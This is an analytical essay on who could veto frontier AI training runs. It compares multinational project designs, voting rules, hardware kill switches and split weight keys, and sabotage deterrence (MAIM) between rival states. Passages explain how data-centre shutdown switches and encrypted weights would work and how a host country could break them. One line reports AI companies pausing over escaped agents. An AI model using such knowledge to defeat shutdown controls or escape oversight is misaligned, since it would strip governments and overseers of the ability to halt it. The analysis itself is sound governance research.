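A shared project can gain power over its rivals in two ways. Its members can ban similar work elsewhere, which brings back most of the difficulties of a treaty. Or the project can get so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, in which the first project to build superintelligence disarms other countries or stops their AI projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought admits that this is speculative. Even if it happened, members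 would gain their veto over everyone else only after their own project had built superintelligence, which is the most dangerous step.

### When a vote is a veto

Suppose four countries own a project, with shares of 52%, 16%, 16% and 16%, and a training run needs two thirds of the votes. The largest member can block a run alone, because the others have only 48%. The small members can block a run only if all three oppose it, because the largest member needs just one of them to reach 68%.

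The result changes with the voting rule:

| Who opposes the run | Two thirds must approve it | A simple majority must approve it | Two thirds must vote to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest member | No run | No run | Run goes ahead |
| One or two small members | Run goes ahead | Run goes ahead | Run goes ahead |
| All three small members | No run | Run goes ahead | Run goes ahead |
| The largest and one small member | No run | No run | No run |

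Even under the first rule, the small members have a veto only if they stay united. The largest member needs the support of just one of them to start a run, so it can offer each a private deal, such as extra chips. A small member that expects another to accept has little reason to refuse.

### Intelsat

Governments have used weighted votes like these before to run an important technology. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat, which owned and managed a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in the system and received a return, and their votes depended on how much they used it.

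According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. If Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch by two months but not stop it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

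The allies later gained more power. The founders had promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 new rules capped the American vote at 40%. The new agreement needed approval from two thirds of the members, holding at least two thirds of the shares, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States could therefore have blocked the change, but it accepted a smaller vote. It might be less willing to give up votes over a technology it expected to bring a permanent advantage over every other country.

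Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, but its members never had a veto over outsiders. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. National and regional systems followed, then fibre-optic cables. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper is a working note, and Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Members would also agree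 not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without the project's approval.

The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision.

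The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the second requirement. Without it, the United States would need only about another 15% of the votes to pass a major decision, and could get them from countries that bought shares later. The decision could then pass even if all eight other founders voted against it.

Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions in either version. If Anthropic's January run exceeded the limit, the United States could approve it with its own 52%, even if the other founders objected. Adding training runs to the list would easily fix this, but it would make the project less attractive to Washington. Forethought gives the United States a majority because the plan would otherwise be less feasible.

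The limit would probably still let rivals train a model like GPT-5, though Forethought would let the project change it as training methods improve.

### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project for "bridge powers", countries that have strong AI researchers and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The project is meant to end their dependence on American or Chinese models, which a foreign government or company could withdraw. Many of the paper's contributors work at Oxford University, and one is Yoshua Bengio.

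The project would let its members share very large costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. The partners would start far behind the United States in computing power. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7% as much AI computing power as the United States in October 2025. They are stronger in talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

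The blueprint combines oversight by member governments with freedom for the project's managers, and warns against slow decisions by consensus. It has no voting rule, and it does not ban other projects. Members might gain a model that nobody could take away from them and a stronger position in negotiations, but not the power to stop Anthropic.

### Shareholders and a host government

Private investors could also own part of the project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a company in which people and governments around the world, including rivals of the country where it is based, could buy shares. Some shares would carry more votes than others. In the paper's example, an ordinary share has one vote and the most powerful kind has 1,000, so a founder with one of the most powerful shares could outvote an investor with 999 ordinary ones.

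The host government (the United States in Bostrom's main example) could still forbid a release or halt development until the company met safety standards. Foreign governments could vote their shares, regulate sales at home and lobby Washington. The host would therefore have the only dependable veto, much as it does now. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and presents it as an option to compare with others.

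The model works with one company or several. If there are several, shareholders in one have no say over the others. To keep it to one, the United States would have to refuse licences to that company's competitors and press other countries to ban theirs.

### One project and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most exclusive design. Only the consortium could train the most advanced models, at a highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Members would forbid all other training runs above a set size (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP) and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger models only after proving the earlier ones safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop.

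*Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so MAGIC's researchers would not have to race anyone. A vote in MAGIC would then give a member much more power than a vote in the bridge powers' project, because no one outside MAGIC could lawfully go ahead.

But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what the voting rules would be. If each member had a veto, the most pessimistic government could stop all frontier development. If the United States and China had most of the votes, the other members would give up their own projects and gain very little say. Members might also know little about what they were voting on, because the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

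Hausenloy and colleagues also do not address whether governments would agree to the ban or what laws would enforce it. MAGIC would need the same inspections and penalties as a treaty that restricts every developer, and its members would also have to run a laboratory together. But they would share what it produced, such as new medicines, which gives them a reason to join that a simple prohibition lacks.

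### Clubs led by the United States

Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States stays in charge. If a first joint training run went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Private developers could then join it or build smaller models. That might reduce the West's frontier projects from about four to one without a law banning the others.

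Belfield considers several ways of giving the allies votes, but thinks Washington would fear deadlock or being outvoted. Washington would more likely consult them and then make the decision itself. The allies could still object, or leave and withdraw their money and supplies. The threat to leave is a weak veto over a particular training run, because the chips would already be in American data centres.

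The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a looser coalition at a private lunch with G7 leaders in France on 17 June 2026. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that they wanted the United States to lead it and to exclude China. Amodei suggested cooperation on access to frontier models, chip trade, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards. Neither proposal included a vote on training. The suspension of Anthropic's best models five days earlier had added to European fears of an American "kill switch".

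Amodei had made a fuller case that month in an essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential". Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, explains that Amodei wants governments to be able to block or withdraw a model that fails independent tests. Under Amodei's proposal, a coalition of democracies would also coordinate their rules, share chips and restrict their adversaries' access. A member government could therefore stop a release, but the coalition would have no joint power over training.

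Ryan objects that a closed group cannot inspect the projects outside it, and that other countries have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors had to work for rivals as well as friends. The inspection problem seems more serious for a veto, since China is the only other country with several leading developers. Amodei's September plan would bring in authoritarian governments only as its last step.

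The table scores each design as if governments had set it up.

| Design | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AI | Partly: members' runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Mostly, among members | Yes, but the US can approve a run alone | Partly: outsiders who break the limit lose AI trade | Partly: the host could take over |
| Bridge-power partnership | No: one project | Only of its own work | Not yet | Only over itself | Untested |
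| Open global investment | No, unless governments ban rivals | Partly: through the host's oversight | Mostly: the host can block | Partly: the host's laws | Partly: the host could change the terms |
| MAGIC | Potentially: worldwide, if all capable states join | Partly: cloud companies monitor large runs | No: it has no voting rule | Partly: national bans and chip controls | Partly: better methods would erode the limit |
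| Allied partnership | Partly: Western developers | Mostly, among members | Yes: the US decides | Partly: it controls new chips | Partly: allies can leave |
| Coalition of democracies | No: China is outside | Partly: tests before release | Partly: each government decides on releases | Partly: market bans and chip controls | Untested |

### Would a lead buy time?

A small group of allies could probably start sooner than a worldwide body. The United States kept the first Intelsat talks small for this reason. Some allies already share military intelligence, which would make it easier for them to trust one another with model weights.

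The larger benefit would be more time for safety work. A company that pauses alone can use only its short lead over the next American developer, whereas a project that included all American developers could use the whole American lead over China. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. In most of these designs, though, the US government would decide whether to pause.

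Leaving China out could also cancel the benefit. In the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.4, or a 60% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut the risk to 20%. But if forming the project without China also doubled the enmity to 1, the risk would return to 60%.

The designers have tried to make their projects less threatening. Bostrom would let a rival country buy perhaps 20% of the company, though he concedes that this is not currently enough to make China abandon its own projects. Forethought would invite China to buy shares as an ordinary member, but even buying all 23% on offer would not let China block a two-thirds vote. Belfield thinks spying makes a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that the allied project could instead send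 Beijing edited test results. He also argues that it would frighten Beijing less than a purely American project, because Washington could hardly prepare a surprise attack without its partners noticing. This might calm Beijing a little, but the partnership would also extend the chip controls that China already resents.

A shared project may also speed up the race directly. The bridge powers would add another developer at or near the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues hope this developer would encourage others to be more responsible, because companies would have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety. Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more power to stop and start development. For the allies, this looks like a bad trade unless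 they get a vote on when to stop.

### If the host takes over

All these votes depend on the host country respecting them. Half of the chips in Forethought's project would be in the United States, as would the main clusters in Belfield's. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war the United States shut them out of decisions and denied them the atomic bomb.

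The proposed safeguards are mostly technical. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. In Bostrom's version, the data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them coded messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to stay silent to halt the machines. Belfield describes chips that would not begin a training run until every party had approved it, which would give each party a full veto over the project.

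These locks could matter more than shares. New Zealand would probably have less than 2% of the votes in Forethought's project, but it could turn everything off if its switch worked without the others. Bostrom's keys are meant to protect foreign investors from seizure, but countries could also use them to stop a dangerous run.

The locks probably would not survive a host determined to break them. Today's chips are not secure enough for remote shutdown, and American engineers would have physical access to the machines. Even if the locks held, the United States could hire the project's researchers and train a new model on other chips. Bostrom suggests further deterrents, including data centres abroad and wealthy American shareholders who would lose money if their government seized the company. But those shareholders would also lose money in a long halt, so they would probably resist one too.

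Allies would have the most influence before they joined, while the US government still wanted their money and chips. They could refuse to invest until training runs required a two-thirds vote and independent engineers had tried to break the locks.

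## Does the threat of sabotage already act as a veto?

A government with no vote in a foreign AI project and no treaty to invoke could still try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would do this to any rival that tried to use AI to dominate the others, and that each must already take this risk into account. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

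If the threat of sabotage already deters AI projects, China may have a veto over some American training runs, and the United States over some Chinese ones, although neither has signed an agreement to that effect. The veto would cover only projects that look like a bid for dominance, so it might not apply to the run Anthropic has planned for January.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas sabotage would stop an AI project before it finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, instead compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

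### Five things that must be true

The threat restrains a developer only if all of these hold:

1. A rival government can see the project.
2. It judges the project intolerable.
3. It can disable the project.
4. The developer's government believes that the rival would act.
5. The developer's government therefore holds the project back.

The argument starts from the fear that a country that built a superintelligence could use it to overpower the rest, or could lose control of it and endanger them anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier projects are easy targets at present. Their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chips come from a fragile supply chain. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money and slow it down.

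In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in a similar chain. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. Raising each estimate by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%.

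Multiplying the estimates assumes they are largely independent, though Delaney notes that China is more likely to act if it expects the United States to give way. His test is also lenient, because it counts a six-month delay as a success.

### When would a rival act?

The clearest threshold Hendrycks and colleagues offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. The threshold is also easy to approach in small steps. If AI systems did 60% of a company's research in March and 65% in April, neither month would look like the moment to attack.

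Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think a vague threshold can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Early, mild sabotage could show a developer where the threshold is.

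The power grid is an easier case, though, because everyone already regards an attack on it as hostile and the threat only has to preserve the status quo. Training a frontier model is normal business, and a rival would have to persuade a developer to stop work already under way.

Detecting the project is also hard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can assess new training methods. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed less hardware. A government that watched only hardware could miss a breakthrough, or it could mistake an ordinary cloud service's chips for a secret project and attack them.

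Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect. It would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, and other states would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Even a government with good information might not be alarmed enough to act. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could stay close behind the United States or steal its models, and that its nuclear weapons might still protect it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step would let one country dominate.

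Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do the research. This is the crux of the debate. A rival has little reason for sabotage if progress stays gradual, but may have too little time for it if progress suddenly accelerates.

### Delay is not denial

Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects developers to recover from lesser attacks by restoring an earlier version of the model. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

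A developer could also spread its training across many sites or move it somewhere better protected. Delaney counters that this would take long enough for China to catch up, and that a government might not trust its own model with military work if it suspected tampering.

The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a country even if sabotage usually succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a country which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope its programme survives.

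The less likely sabotage is to succeed, the more extra damage it must do to deter the developer. Let V be the value of finishing the project, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and D any extra damage the developer's country suffers when that happens. If halting voluntarily is worth 0, carrying on has an expected value of (1 − q)V − qD. When D is zero, carrying on is better at any q below 100%. To deter the developer, the extra damage must exceed a quarter of V if sabotage works 80% of the time, and four times V if it works 20% of the time.

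Weak sabotage therefore deters only if the rival adds heavy punishment. MIRI warns that such punishment would mean attacking much more than AI projects, which would raise the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. It could push a developer towards safer methods, force the developer to spend money on protection and reveal how determined the developer is. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but deterrence of this kind is not a veto, since the developer could still finish the training run.

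### Too costly to believe, or too easy to trigger

A state considering sabotage has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney use American policy on cyberattacks to argue against MAIM. If the United States might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China may decide that sabotage is too dangerous. It might rather risk being dominated by the United States than risk nuclear war.

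Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination by a rival would cost a government 1,000 and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. The attack is worthwhile only if the government is sufficiently sure that the project would lead to domination:

| Expected cost of attacking, including the risk of war | How sure the government must be |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 4% |
| 100 | More than 20% |
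| 500 or more | No level of certainty is enough |

In the bottom row, the developer can ignore the threat. In the top row, the threat is believable, but a 4% suspicion is enough to start an attack, so false alarms would be common. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of this "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The middle row is more stable, but only if both governments make similar estimates.

Waiting can also make an attack less effective. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 10% as the developer dispersed its chips, a government that stood to lose 20 by attacking would later need to be more than 20% sure instead of 4%. It would therefore have a reason to attack early, while weak evidence was still enough. AI Frontiers describes how this could escalate, with each side tempted to strike because it expects the other to. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough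 could block the attack, "basically creating a veto power" over the other side's threat.

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the race to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the danger is real but blame the race itself. They think that governments could consider sabotage with or without a theory about it, and that clear warnings, gradual escalation and inspections would make it less dangerous.

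The two camps want governments to do opposite things. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI projects vulnerable and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, and would disperse and protect American ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over restricting the pace of AI. If Washington followed the second camp's advice, war might become less likely, but China would lose much of whatever veto it has.

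### Does every nuclear power have a veto?

In an online discussion of who would hold a veto, a member of MIRI's governance team said that at least every nuclear-armed country would. That would give a veto to nine states, including Pakistan and North Korea but not Germany, Japan or the Netherlands.

Nuclear weapons make a government hard to ignore, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe, particularly when the developer's country can retaliate. A government whose arsenal would survive a rival's superintelligence also has less to fear from it, and so less reason to make the threat. The threat is most plausible from a government that expects its arsenal to become useless soon. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot compete in AI.

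If all nine states did have working vetoes, the most frightened government would decide for everyone.

### What has happened so far

Companies do not behave as though foreign governments could veto their training runs. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their pauses, they cited safety problems or escaped agents, not the risk of a foreign attack. In the published results of the three Trump–Xi meetings, neither country named a level of AI that it would use force to prevent.

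In April 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Mazarr answers that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to see the race this way so far. American officials believe they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

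The idea has some support in Washington. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, lists sabotage among the American options if China develops artificial general intelligence first. Missile strikes are his last and most dangerous option. But a former official's list does not commit the US government to anything.

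Iran has attacked data centres, but there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from training a frontier model. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages and show that data centres are exposed in a conflict. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it.

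Sabotage may have happened in secret. It could have slowed a project, but a developer that blamed faulty equipment would have learned nothing about what a rival would tolerate.

Defenders of MAIM can fairly say that nobody has yet crossed the threshold of fully automated AI research, and that successful deterrence would prevent attacks. So the fact that companies train models openly does not disprove their prediction. The prediction would have better support if a government stopped a project just short of that threshold and cited a rival's likely reaction. Until something like that happens, there is little reason to think the threat restrains the training runs that companies are planning now.

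### Turning the threat into an institution

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that deterrence will develop into inspections and off-switches that rivals control jointly. A proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" goes much further. It is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority in the early 1950s.

An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, far from cities, and supervise the development of advanced AI there. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could restrict its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

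A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could also stop the work by switching off the computers, even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site, which is one reason to build the sites far from cities.

With ten members, any three could order a halt. If each member had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a safe run for a dangerous one, this rule would stop a safe run 7% of the time, compared with 65% if any one member could order a halt. Either rule would stop almost every dangerous run if each member also had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous run for a safe one.

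Such an arrangement would address several weaknesses of MAIM. Governments would monitor known sites instead of relying on spies. They would vote on whether to stop a project instead of privately guessing when to attack it, and they could switch it off without starting a war. Most importantly, a government that knew it could still stop the project next month would have less reason to strike today.

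Setting up such an organisation would be difficult. The United States and China would have to place most of their best chips under its supervision, a larger concession than either has considered. The organisation would also need secure remote switches, which current chips lack. If a host country seized a site, the other members would again have to rely on threatening an attack.

The plan for persuading reluctant countries is even riskier. France, Britain and other European states would form a coalition, strengthen their nuclear deterrents and warn that they might respond with escalating measures if anyone developed very advanced AI outside a cooperative system. The warnings would be deliberately vague and would apply even to allies. The proposal's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, since the warnings could push American developers to hide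 and protect their projects before the coalition had any switch to use.

### Which conditions does deterrence meet?

The threat of sabotage does not fully meet any of the five conditions for a working veto. It comes closest on coverage, because a government can threaten a foreign project without anyone's consent. The second row assumes that governments have set up multi-sovereign deterrence as proposed.

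| Arrangement | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Partly: large projects that look like bids for dominance | Partly: spies see buildings better than research | No: each government decides alone | Partly: it may delay a project without stopping it | No: developers can disperse, and an attack could lead to war |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Potentially: if the US and China hand over control of their chips | Mostly: a few monitored sites, though small secret ones could remain | Yes: a set minority can order a halt | Partly: it needs secure switches, with force in reserve | Untested: a host could seize a site, and better methods need fewer chips |
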